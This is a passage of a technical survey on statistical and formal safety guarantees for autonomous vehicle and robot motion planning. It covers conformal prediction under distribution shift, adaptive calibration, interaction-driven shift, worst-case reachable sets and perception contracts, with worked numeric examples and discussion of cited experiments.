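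The allowance for growth is useful because total variation distance does not measure how far the errors shift. Suppose all errors lie between 10 and 12 cm in clear weather and light fog adds 3 cm to each. The old and new ranges do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, even though 3 cm of extra margin would be enough.

The method does not supply the limit. Gibbs and Candès point out that it has no data from which to estimate the shift, so it has to use one fixed, conservative value. A fixed limit is reasonable for some changes, such as fog, because a developer can drive through artificial fog on a test track and measure how much the errors grow. It is much harder to set a limit for how people behave in a city where nobody has recorded their behaviour.

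### Correcting the margin after each error

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no such limit. It checks whether each region contained the pedestrian and adjusts the next region accordingly. In the version by Gibbs and Candès, the region at step t uses a working failure probability δ_t, which changes by the rule

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the region missed the pedestrian and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers δ_t by 0.0095, which widens the next region. A success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes offset one miss.

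The guarantee comes from adding up these changes. If δ_t falls below zero, the region becomes infinite and cannot miss. If it rises above one, the region is empty and must miss. So δ_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and over T steps

| (1/T) Σ err_t − δ | ≤ ( max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + γ ) / (Tγ).

If δ_t starts at 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.96/10 = 0.096 after 1,000 steps. This bound alone guarantees only that the average error is within 0.096 of its 5% target, so at most 14.6%. Nearly all of this slack is for error rates below the target, which are harmless. By the same sum, misses can exceed the target of 50 by at most (δ₁ + γ)/γ = 6, so there are at most 56 misses in 1,000 steps.

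This guarantee holds for any traffic, even if an opponent chose the pedestrians' movements, but only on average over time. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), the usual guarantee for each step is impossible in this setting.

A guarantee on the average error doesn't prevent all the misses from happening in one storm. Suppose the car updates δ_t once per encounter and keeps the same 999 scores. It first meets 950 pedestrians in dry weather, all of whom stay inside their regions. By then δ_t has risen from 0.05 to 0.525, and the margin has shrunk to slightly less than the median recorded error. Then a storm begins, and the next 50 pedestrians all leave their regions. Each miss lowers δ_t, which ends at exactly 0.05. The average error over the 1,000 encounters is 5%, but coverage during the storm is zero.

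A long quiet period can shrink the margin in this way before any sudden change, although a storm in which every forecast fails is an extreme case. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the general objection that long-run coverage does not ensure reliable coverage at any given time, and that a method can achieve it without using the data. For example, a planner could achieve 95% coverage by using an infinite region 19 times out of every 20 and an empty region the other time.

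Tracking each kind of weather separately is a partial remedy. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) discusses coverage guarantees for separate groups in sequential data. If the car kept a separate δ_t for rain, starting at 0.05, the sum above would allow at most 8 misses among the 50 people it met in the storm. But this δ_t could also rise during a year of drizzle, so the margin might again be too small when the first storm arrived.

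A larger γ makes the regions adapt faster but fluctuate more. With γ = 0.01, six misses in a row lower δ_t from 0.05 to −0.007, and the next 16 regions are infinite. A planner that updates at 2 Hz would then have no admissible plan for eight seconds.

Even if traffic never changes, the number of misses varies by chance. For a perfectly calibrated method that misses independently 5% of the time, the standard deviation of that number is about 7 after 1,000 steps and 218 after a million. The adaptive rule never allows more than 6 misses above the target, however long the car drives, so it has to widen and narrow its regions to offset pure chance. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that, when the data do not shift, any method makes coverage at individual steps worse if its bound on the average error over T steps shrinks faster than 1/√T. A bound that shrinks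 like 1/√T need not worsen that coverage by more than a constant factor. The paper's method uses ordinary calibration and departs from it only when the number of misses would otherwise leave the permitted range.

For a car, the looser bound looks preferable, since a region that is too small is dangerous and one that is too large can make the car brake. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a stricter requirement, that the number of misses never exceed its target level at any point during deployment. Even with exactly calibrated predictions, misses sometimes exceed that level by chance, so preventing this can require larger prediction sets.

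In practice, the adaptive rule can work well when conditions change slowly. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 shares with a target coverage of 90%. They chose to plot four shares on which the fixed method clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage on these four stayed within the range expected from chance, and it also did well on the other shares. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, in which 50 misses are normal, so ten misses in a row might hardly be visible. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), their follow-up, has bounds for shorter periods and doesn't require knowing how fast the distribution shifts. Those bounds describe coverage only if we also assume that coverage varies smoothly with the chosen level.

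### Planning with adaptive regions

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses these regions in a model predictive controller. The planner needs no calibration set because it computes the regions from the errors it observed earlier in the same drive.

The error of a forecast several steps ahead is known only after those steps have passed. With a three-second forecast, a car at 10 m/s has by then covered the 30 m to the crossing. Dixit and colleagues therefore update each region with the error of an older forecast for the same number of steps ahead. They acknowledge that old and new errors are not identically distributed, and their theorem uses only one-step-ahead forecasts.

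They set out to keep the probability of safety at or above 1 − δ at every time. What they prove is an average:

(1/T) Σ P( c(x, Y) ≥ 0 at step t ) ≥ 1 − δ − (δ₁ + γ)/(Tγ).

This is much weaker than a guarantee for a whole drive. With δ = δ₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the right-hand side for a drive of 60 steps is 0.85, which allows nine unsafe steps on average. Even for an endless drive, the bound would allow three unsafe steps in every 60, so at one step per second, every minute could contain a violation. The planner with fixed calibration has no violations in 95% of drives if its assumptions hold.

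The theorem also assumes that the optimiser always finds a plan, which it could not do with an infinite region. In practice, Dixit and colleagues replace the infinite region with one based on the largest error that the obstacle's physical limits allow. This is sensible, but it reintroduces the kind of bound on behaviour used in worst-case proofs. They also stop δ_t from falling below zero. This discards part of the correction for earlier misses, so the limit on the number of misses no longer follows from adding up the changes in δ_t.

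In Dixit and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated drone avoids a flying frisbee, with 1,000 simulations for each δ. At δ = 0.05, the optimisation was feasible in 80.9% of cases, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of them. At δ = 0.025, it was feasible in 83.8% of cases, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. The two comparison methods were feasible more often, between 87.4% and 97.6% of the time, and always avoided the frisbee when they were, but they kept the drone further from it. Dixit and colleagues count the smaller distance as an advantage, and it is one for a drone in a tight space. But the theorem assumes that the optimisation is feasible. That assumption failed in more than 16% of cases at both values of δ, and the success rates exclude those cases. They attribute the failures to sudden jumps in region size when γ is too large.

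Huang, He and Miao (2025), in *CUQDS*, similarly recalibrate the uncertainty of existing vehicle-trajectory predictors online and test the method on motion-forecasting benchmarks. Their method covers the forecasts but not the plan. Liang and colleagues note that real deployments rarely preserve exchangeability, and they divide the work between two planners. One plans the long route in advance with a fixed calibration set, which makes sense because there is no feedback yet at that stage. The other replans locally with adaptive regions.

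### Generating calibration scores for the traffic at hand

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the stronger guarantee for a whole drive. They assume that traffic varies with something the car can observe, such as density or visibility, and call this the nuisance parameter η. A developer records traffic at several values of η and uses the recordings to train a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise, step by step, into samples that resemble its training data. During the drive, the car measures η and uses the model to generate calibration scores for that value.

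Generating whole trajectories with the model takes too long, so the experiments use a version that generates the prediction errors directly. From these errors the car calibrates its regions for the whole drive in the usual way. It then adds a robust margin, because the generated scores may differ from the real ones by a distance of up to r. The theorem guarantees that the car stays safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that r is at least as large as the true distance and the optimiser finds a plan in every cycle.

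Rahaman and colleagues ran the tests in a simulated two-lane corridor in ORCA, with two moving obstacles and δ = 0.1. They created ten shifted environments by changing the obstacles' speeds slightly and moving their goals a little further sideways each time. They trained the diffusion model on every second environment and held out the other five. The parameter η was the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. The tests did not vary traffic density, the paper's leading example.

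They compared four controllers, first letting each plan only once at the start.

| Calibration scores | Margin for shift | Safety with a single plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from one environment | None | Frequent violations |
| Generated for the measured η | None | Some violations |
| Generated for the measured η | Estimated from test data | Nearly perfect |
| Generated for the measured η | Computed from a formula | Nearly perfect |

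Both controllers with a margin also reached the 90% coverage target in all ten environments. With replanning, even the controllers without a margin had fewer collisions, although their coverage remained poor, so collisions alone would have been weak evidence about the regions. The paper shows the rates in a chart without giving the numbers. It also says the robust plans are not overly conservative, but supports this only with a picture of example drives. A comparison of travel times would have been more convincing.

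The results show that a margin is necessary even when the generated scores come from the right value of η. They are less convincing on new environments, because four of the five unseen ones lie between two that the model was trained on, and the fifth is only one small step outside that range. The experiment therefore mostly tests interpolation along a single, well-chosen parameter. η would not distinguish two cities that have the same traffic density but whose pedestrians behave quite differently.

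The distance r is supposed to cover such differences, but the developer has to find it first, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this requires prior knowledge. They propose either estimating r directly from a few trajectories in the new environment or calculating it with a formula that uses the diffusion model's error on a small validation set collected there. If no data from the new environment are available, they pool recordings from the most similar known environments. The paper's conclusion that the method works with little or no deployment data therefore depends on how similar those environments are to the new one.

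A developer who has data from the new environment could also calibrate on it directly. For δ = 0.1, nine recordings give a finite region, and with 99 the margin is the tenth-largest error. The diffusion model helps if r can be estimated from fewer recordings than direct calibration needs. This is doubtful for the distance used in the experiments, which is the largest amount by which any score has to move to turn one distribution into the other. That distance depends on rare, large errors, which a small sample is likely to miss. If the estimate of r is too low, the theorem does not apply, and δ does not include the probability of this happening.

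The formula bounds the root-mean-square movement between the two distributions, which can be small even if a few scores move a long way. Using it to bound the largest movement needs a separate argument.

Computing time is a smaller problem. Planning alone takes 42 ms per step, and generating 500 to 1,000 scores brings the total to just under half a second. Rahaman and colleagues call this feasible in real time under a one-second limit, but their simulator advances in steps of an eighth of a second. A vehicle could avoid the delay by generating the scores in advance for a range of values of η. Since there is only one parameter, a developer might even interpolate the margins between known environments without a diffusion model. The experiments do not test this simpler alternative.

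Rahaman and colleagues leave two cases to future work: environments that shift several times during deployment, and road users who respond to the car.

### When the limits in a proof go out of date

A worst-case proof shows that a plan is safe if every road user keeps to the stated limits, and this conditional claim remains true when traffic changes. On a market day with ten people at the kerb, for example, the proof still holds, but the car will find fewer plans that pass the check.

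The limits themselves can become false. Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement, with its edge 4 m from the car's path, and the planner is designed for somebody emerging at up to 2 m/s. At that speed, a person would take 1.75 seconds to come within half a metre of the path, which is the time the car needs to stop from 10 m/s. Then a company starts renting out e-scooters that travel at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s). A rider on the pavement could come within half a metre of the path in 0.63 seconds, when the car is still travelling at about 9 m/s.

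The verifier takes the 2 m/s limit as an input, so it accepts the same plans before and after the scooters arrive. The car's sensors can reveal a violation of the limit only when the scooter comes out from behind the van. A similar problem arises where delivery riders routinely ride the wrong way in a cycle lane and the software has ruled this out because it is unlawful.

The developer can raise the limit to 5.6 m/s, and the proof then covers scooters too. But the car would have to pass the van slowly enough to stop within 0.63 seconds, including the half-second planning step. With braking at 8 m/s², that means 1 m/s. Deciding whether scooters on the pavement are common enough to justify this requires data on how often they appear, which a worst-case proof was meant to make unnecessary.

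Some limits are easier to keep up to date than others. A fleet can check the assumed top speed of pedestrians against every pedestrian it tracks, so a new kind of vehicle soon shows up in the logs. The assumed maximum braking of the car in front is harder to check, because drivers brake as hard as they can only in emergencies. If a fleet records 3,000 emergency stops and none exceeds 8 m/s², the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand emergency stops do. This statistical conclusion assumes that future cars brake like the recorded ones, so distribution shift can also undermine the evidence for the proof's premise.

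### Can the car check the premises while it drives?

| Guarantee | Premise | What the car can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration | New encounters resemble the recordings | Only a rise in misses, after many encounters |
| Reweighting | The likelihood ratios are right, and people behave as before in the same conditions | A new mix of weather quickly; changed behaviour only through misses |
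| Robust calibration | The shift stays within the chosen limit | A large excess, after many encounters |
| Adaptive calibration | The car sees the outcome of each forecast | Whether an outcome is missing, once it is due |
| Worst-case proof | Everyone stays within the limits | A single visible violation, once it has begun |

These observations can show that a premise has failed, but not that it will hold in the next encounter. Suppose the true coverage falls from 95% to 92%. A statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate needs about 380 encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. By then, about 11 more regions will have missed than at 95% coverage. A large fleet can collect 380 encounters quickly, but if the change affects only one street, most of the fleet's data are irrelevant.

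With Rahaman and colleagues' method, the car can measure η continuously and detect immediately when it falls outside the recorded range. But the only way to test whether η still captures what matters, and whether r is large enough, is to compare forecasts with what people then do, as with fixed calibration.

The adaptive method depends least on assumptions about traffic, but it requires complete feedback. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van before the three seconds are over, the software cannot check whether its forecast was right. If it skips such cases, the long-run bound applies only to pedestrians who stayed in view.

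## What if the car's own driving changes how others behave?

Every calibration set records people who met a car driven in a particular way. Suppose a developer records 999 encounters between pedestrians at the crossing and a cautious car that slows for everyone at the kerb, and many pedestrians respond by walking across. The predictor's errors give a radius of 1.2 m, and with this margin the planner no longer slows for people forecast to stay 4 m away. Pedestrians now meet a faster car. Some set off, notice that it is not slowing and step back, which hardly anyone did in the recordings. The predictor fails to predict this movement, and the 1.2 m region may contain far fewer than 95% of pedestrians. The developer can recalibrate on new recordings, but the new radius changes how the car drives, which changes how pedestrians behave again.

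In an interaction-driven shift, the car's own policy, meaning the plan or rule that determines its controls, changes how others behave. A shift caused by rain, by contrast, happens whatever the car does. D(π) denotes the distribution of pedestrians' trajectories when the car follows policy π. If the policy changes from π_old to π_new after calibration, the calibration scores come from D(π_old) but the new score comes from D(π_new). The new score is then no longer equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the basic proof fails at its first step. Lindemann and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the car's actions do not affect the distribution of trajectories.

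The problem also occurs outside robotics. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They look for a stable point, where a model is the best one for the data its own use produces.

When a car's driving changes how others behave, its prediction regions can become too large or too small, and it is hard to guess which. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, simulated vehicles that cross paths and avoid one another. With two vehicles and a permitted miss rate of 15%, regions calibrated once missed only 0.3% of positions and were so large that some pairs deadlocked. With three vehicles and a permitted rate of 10%, the regions missed 40.4%. All three vehicles in the second test began using calibrated margins, so the shift was probably larger than if only one had.

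### One update, step by step

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) resolves this circular dependence by changing the policy in steps and bounding the effect of each step. The car starts with a radius already known to be safe and drives the resulting plan many times. The developer recalibrates on those drives to get a radius q that is valid for that plan, then adds an allowance M for the pedestrians' reaction before switching to a new plan.

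The allowance comes from a sensitivity constant β, with

‖y(π_new) − y(π_old)‖ ≤ β ‖π_new − π_old‖.

The left side is the largest distance, at any time, between the trajectories that the same pedestrian with the same intentions would follow under the two plans. The right side, M, is β times the largest difference between the two plans' controls at any time. A pedestrian who would have stayed within q of her forecast position under the old plan stays within q + M of it under the new one. If at least 95% of pedestrians satisfied the first condition, at least 95% satisfy the second. This holds even if the old and new trajectories are not exchangeable.

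Suppose the car at the crossing starts with a radius of 2.5 m, and recalibration gives q = 1.2 m. A smaller radius lets the car brake up to 0.6 m/s² more gently. If β is 0.5 m per m/s², the pedestrian's position can change by at most 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 m, so the next radius is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 m. The developer records new encounters while the car drives with this radius, then repeats the process.

A small circle remains inside each update, because M depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the new radius. One solution is to search for the smallest radius r that satisfies

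r ≥ q + β ‖π(r) − π_old‖,

which requires computing a plan for every candidate radius. The quicker solution assumes that the controls change by at most L_U for each metre of radius. With κ = βL_U, the next radius has a formula whenever q is below the old radius:

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ).

In the example, L_U = 0.6 m/s² per metre gives κ = 0.3, and the formula gives (1.2 + 0.75)/1.3 = 1.5 m again. κ measures the strength of the feedback, because changing the radius by one metre can change the radius that the car needs by up to κ metres.

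If q is well above the radius in use, β was probably too small, since the allowance should have covered the reaction. The method then enlarges the radius using a second formula that works only when κ < 1. But by the time the developer sees that q is too high, the car has already driven with a radius that was too small.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, for κ < 1/3, the radius converges to a value that the update leaves unchanged, apart from sampling error. The 1/3 limit comes from the updates that enlarge the radius. If the process starts above the final value and sampling error is negligible, the radius only shrinks, and their equations then imply convergence for every κ < 1.

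The safety of a single update does not depend on convergence. Each update is valid unless its calibration set is unlucky, which has a 5% probability in the paper's experiments. After 20 updates, the probability that every calibration set was good enough could be as low as 36% if the calibrations are independent, so a developer who plans many updates should set the probability of an unlucky set much lower than 5%.

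Other methods of repeated calibration give less protection before they converge. Binny and Dixit start with no margin for prediction errors and recalibrate until the radius settles, and their safety guarantee applies only then. In their two-vehicle test, the controller without a margin had collisions in 43% of runs, a rate acceptable only in a simulator. With three vehicles, the radius settled after four rounds but began to change again when calibration continued. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) also alternates between planning and calibration, in simulated crowds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that its guarantee, too, holds only after convergence, which may never happen.

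Strong feedback also limits what any method can guarantee at the stable point. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) measures feedback by L, which is how far the data distribution shifts, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the predictor. When L ≥ 1, no method can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every environment with that L unless it allows prediction sets that contain every possible outcome. The proof uses two environments that look almost the same under any predictor but have opposite stable points because of small differences in the feedback. When L < 1, the number of recordings needed grows like 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times as large at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and a hundred times as large at L = 0.9. L and κ measure different things, so these factors do not apply directly to a car with κ = 0.9.

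*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a stable point, however strongly the predictions affect the behavior they predict. But this stability concerns prediction loss and does not make the car safe before the algorithm reaches that point.

### A simulated pedestrian and five quadcopters

In the first experiment by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car passes a pedestrian who walks at 0.5 m/s and moves away from the car more quickly as it gets closer. By design, the predictor does not account for this reaction. The car must stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian for five seconds, the target coverage is 90%, and each calibration uses 1,000 drives. The comparison separates the effects of the method's two parts.

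| Method | Recalibrates after each change | Adds M | Coverage of the pedestrian's trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Stays at the target |
| Recalibration only | Yes | No | Near zero at first, recovers later |
| One calibration, then transfer | No | Yes | Falls to near zero |
| One calibration without interaction | No | No | Falls to near zero |

The full method's radius shrank to about 0.78 m, and the drive's objective value (lower is better) fell. The two methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 m. Their drives had lower objective values, but the region was too small for a pedestrian who reacts to the car.

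The second row is the most informative because it shows that recalibrating on fresh data, which sounds sufficient, can fail while the plan is still changing. The early plans presumably kept so far from the pedestrian that she hardly reacted, which made q small. The next plan passed much closer, and she left the region. Coverage recovered once the plan stopped changing, but a real car would have driven past people while coverage was still too low.

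In the second experiment, one quadcopter flies among five others, with 200 calibration flights per update. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one update and to about 1 m after five, while coverage stayed above 90%. The researchers set κ = 0.6, so their convergence theorem does not apply, but the radius still settled. No method had a collision, including those without M. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions among similarly careful neighbours and reacted little to the changes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method reduces unnecessary caution, but it hardly tests the method's safety.

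It also contains a statistical mistake. The researchers calibrate a radius for each of the five neighbours and use the largest, so that safety holds for all of them at once. But if each neighbour stays inside its region with probability 90%, the probability that all five do so could be as low as 50%. They should have used the largest error among the five in each flight as the score.

### What the method needs from the road

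The statistical method needs a safe starting radius, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any permitted policy. If the predictor forecasts that the pedestrian at the crossing will wait, the starting radius could be 6 m, the radius of her reachable set after three seconds. This is a worst-case bound and affects the car's speed as any worst-case bound would, though the method can relax it later.

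The method also needs about 1,000 drives under each fixed policy, from comparable situations. A fleet could collect these at a busy crossing, but people who pass there every day may become bolder as they learn that the new cars always stop, even while the policy stays the same. The model of the pedestrian's reaction doesn't account for this learning because it includes only the car's current behavior.

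The plans are open-loop, meaning the car chooses all its controls at the start of the encounter and does not revise them when the pedestrian moves. The quadcopter corrects its flight at every step, but it uses only its own position and the original forecasts of the others. Not responding to others' actual movements is a serious restriction for a car, which should brake if somebody steps out. With replanning, comparing two policies would take more than comparing two lists of accelerations, because a small change in the pedestrian's movement can change the car's response, which changes her next movement. β would have to cover the whole exchange.

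Even for open-loop plans, the paper's formula for β can be far too conservative. It uses the Lipschitz constants of the car's and the pedestrian's motion, which limit how much a small change in the present state or controls can change the next state. These effects compound over the steps of the drive. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β of about 190 m per 1 m/s of change in the car's velocity, even assuming the two stay at least 0.8 m apart. Changing the velocity by 0.1 m/s would add 19 m to the radius, yet the car in this simulation can push the pedestrian at no more than 1 m/s for five seconds, so at most 5 m in total. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest estimating β from data instead.

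The estimate takes plans for several radii and uses the steepest change in the trajectories between them. A developer can replay the same pedestrian in a simulator with the same random numbers and a different plan. A real encounter happens only once, so nobody can observe what the pedestrian would have done if the car had braked harder.

A developer could randomly assign encounters to two plans and compare the prediction errors. If braking 0.6 m/s² less raises the 95th percentile of the errors from 1.2 m to 1.35 m, the slope between the two plans is 0.25 m per m/s², but this does not bound the slope anywhere else. Both plans must be safe enough to test on the public. Such trials would be most useful for plans that lie between two tested ones. For a plan that has already produced 1,000 recordings, direct calibration is simpler.

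### A pedestrian who either crosses or steps back

A finite Lipschitz constant β exists only if small changes in the car's driving cause small changes in others' behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian crosses if the car brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more, and otherwise steps back to the kerb. After three seconds, her positions under the two decisions are about 4 m apart. Reducing the braking from 1.5 to 1.4 m/s² therefore shifts her position by 4 m, which requires β to be at least 40. Reducing it only to 1.49 m/s² requires β to be at least 400, and because the reduction can be arbitrarily small, no finite β covers every case.

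The planner's controls can also jump by several m/s² as the radius grows, because the best plan may switch from passing in front of the pedestrian to waiting for her. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive L_U for convex planning problems with a single best solution, but keeping a minimum distance from a person is not a convex constraint. Searching for r is safer here than using the formula, because the search uses the actual difference between the two plans.

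A population of pedestrians can respond more smoothly to changes in the car's driving than individual pedestrians do. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that lends to everyone above a credit score. Moving the threshold flips the decision for some applicants, and getting the loan changes how likely they are to repay. But a small change in the threshold affects few people, so the overall distribution changes only slightly.

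Suppose the pedestrians at the crossing have different thresholds, spread evenly between 1 and 2 m/s². Changing the car's braking by 0.02 m/s² flips the decision of 2% of them. If the other 98% do not react, coverage falls by at most two percentage points, however far the 2% move, so the developer can keep 95% coverage by calibrating at δ = 0.03. If the other 98% also adjust their walk a little, a small M covers the adjustment, as in robust methods that allow for both large changes by a few people and small changes by the rest.

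This is a better model of people than a single β, but it slows progress. At 0.02 m/s² per update, a total change of 0.6 m/s² takes 30 updates, or 30,000 recorded encounters at 1,000 per update. It also requires knowing how the thresholds are distributed, because if most pedestrians at this crossing decide at almost the same level of braking, even a change of 0.02 m/s² may alter the decisions of a large share of them.

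### Estimating the reaction during the drive

A car in unfamiliar traffic cannot wait for 1,000 encounters. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, instead adjusts the regions at run time. The car compares earlier forecasts with where other vehicles are now. If a vehicle's error exceeds a calibrated limit, the software treats it as an outlier and assumes that interaction has made it harder to predict. It then multiplies the calibration errors by

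1 / (1 − γ exp(−d² / 2h²)),

where d is the distance between the two vehicles, and γ and h set the strength and range of the interaction. With the values in the experiments, γ = 0.2 and h = 8, the errors grow by 25% at zero distance, by 14% at 8 m and by almost nothing at 30 m. The software estimates how far the enlarged errors have shifted from the originals and uses robust conformal prediction to widen that vehicle's region.

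The method is fast enough for a planner that replans continually, and it does not change the regions of predictable vehicles. It uses new observations to decide whether to apply the correction, but it calculates the correction's size from the distance, using a formula that Prashar calls a heuristic. If drivers at a certain junction react twice as strongly as the formula assumes, the coverage guarantee does not hold.

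Prashar tested the method in simulated traffic based on recorded scenes, with a coverage target of 80%. He varied the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% to create unfamiliar behaviour. The failure rate is the share of time steps the car spent in a collision or off the road.

| Regions | Coverage | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 22% |
| Correction for outliers | 77% | 16% |
| Large fixed correction at all times | 93% | 24% |

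The correction recovered most of the lost coverage. The last row shows that a larger region can make driving worse. With vehicles on both sides, the car found no room between the regions and often left the road. A failure rate of 16% is still far too high for a vehicle, so only the comparison matters. The experiment also changed the other vehicles' speeds directly, so part of the shift was not a reaction to the car. The experiment therefore tests the correction for unfamiliar traffic better than it tests the formula for interaction.

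### Reactions inside a worst-case set

The baseline with a large fixed correction is still a statistical method, whereas a reachable set needs no estimate of the reaction. The 6 m disc contains the pedestrian whether she waits, crosses or steps back, and whether or not the car caused her decision. The proof therefore remains valid when the policy changes, and the discontinuity that makes β infinite does not affect it. The drawback is that such sets make the car drive more cautiously.

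The car can still influence the limits. A pedestrian startled by a car that brakes late may run faster than 2 m/s, and a driver may brake unusually hard because the automated car cut in. A developer who measures maximum speeds around a gentle car should check them again around a more assertive one. Reactions can also slow the car's progress without invalidating the safety proofs. If people learn that the car always yields, more of them will step out in front of it.

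Prashar notes that backward reachable sets can reduce some of this caution. They contain the joint states from which a collision can no longer be avoided, even if the car responds to the other road user. However, computing these sets is often intractable.

### A software update is a new policy

When an update changes how the car drives, pedestrians encounter a different policy. This can happen even if only the predictor is replaced and the planner stays the same, which is how the shift arose in Tran and colleagues' simulations. Coverage measured on recordings from before the update therefore does not carry over to the new version without further argument.

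One such argument adds an allowance M to the safety margin. If the new version's controls never differ from the old ones by more than 0.6 m/s², and β really is 0.5, then 0.3 m of extra margin is enough. But the method compares controls at the same moment, so even a small change in timing can require a large M. If the new version still brakes at 5 m/s² but starts half a second later, the controls differ by 5 m/s² during that half-second, and M is 2.5 m.

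The developer can also bound the loss of coverage without a sensitivity constant, by feeding the recorded sensor data from 1,000 encounters to the new version and checking whether it issues the same commands as the old one throughout each encounter. Where it does, the car would have driven identically, so the pedestrian would have had nothing new to react to. If the commands differ in 20 of the 1,000 encounters, the true share of encounters with different commands is probably no more than about 3%. By the total variation bound, coverage cannot fall by more than that share, so 95% becomes about 92% at worst, even if every pedestrian in the changed encounters behaves differently.

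This works well for a bug fix that affects a few rare situations but fails for an update that makes all braking slightly smoother, because the commands then differ in nearly every encounter. The developer could ignore differences too small for a pedestrian to notice, but would need evidence of what pedestrians notice.

For a larger change, the developer has to collect new recordings. A few cars could run the new version with a wider margin, or with a worst-case check on every plan, until they have recorded enough encounters to calibrate it. But that margin or check is part of the policy, so removing it afterwards changes the car's driving again, and pedestrians may respond differently. The developer needs a separate allowance for that change.

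## How can statistical and formal guarantees be combined in one vehicle?

A developer can split the safety argument for a vehicle into a proof and a measurement. The proof shows that the car is safe as long as some assumption A holds, for example that the pedestrian never exceeds a certain speed. The measurement estimates how often A fails in real traffic. Since the car can be unsafe only when A fails,

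P(unsafe) ≤ P(A fails).

The conformal planner of Lindemann and colleagues already has this form. It relies on the pedestrian staying within 1.2 m of her forecast position, and calibration limits the probability that she strays farther to 5%.

A developer can use the same method to estimate how often the premise of a worst-case proof fails. If none of 3,000 pedestrians tracked at similar crossings exceeds 2 m/s, then by the earlier calculation for emergency stops, P(unsafe) for the proof based on the 6 m disc is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

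Most proofs need several assumptions, and by the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Suppose that pedestrians exceed the assumed speed limit in 0.1% of encounters, the sensors misplace them by more than the proof allows in 0.5%, and the brakes are weaker than assumed in 0.2%. The car is then unsafe in at most 0.8% of encounters, even if these failures tend to occur together. But these figures are estimates, and if each has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are right could be as low as 85%.

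### Perception contracts

When the assumption concerns the sensors, researchers call it a perception contract. It specifies how large the perception error can be while the rest of the system remains provably safe.

Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and measures its distance every half-second. It needs 10 m to stop, 5 m for the distance it covers before the next measurement, and 0.5 m of clearance, so it is safe if it brakes whenever the true distance is below 15.5 m. If the camera may overestimate the distance by up to 2 m, the car has to brake whenever the measured distance is below 17.5 m. This proof does not depend on how the neural network estimates distance from the camera's images.

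The developer then counts how often the network breaks the contract. If the count is 20 in 1,000, as in the earlier distance example, the developer can be 97.5% confident that the network breaks the contract in at most about 3.1% of approaches. In conformal prediction, by contrast, the developer chooses the failure probability and the data determine the tolerance. A contract is convenient when the controller is finished but the network changes often, because the developer only has to repeat the count after retraining.

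*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines many such contracts into a safety case. The evidence for a contract can be a proof checked by the program Lean, a series of simulated tests, or an assumption with a stated probability. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. The tool multiplies the two contracts' confidence levels, which requires their evidence to be independent.

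Their main example is an automatic emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car in front with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median is accurate whatever the camera measures. If the camera's reading is above or below both of the others, the median is the radar or laser reading, and if it is between them, the median is the camera's reading, which lies between two accurate values.

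These conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes. The tool counts those scenes as passed and spends all its simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it shows with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees. In a second example, a drone flies along a wall in wind. The proof covers 53% of the scenes, and the lower bound after eight hours is 99.81% instead of 99.61%.

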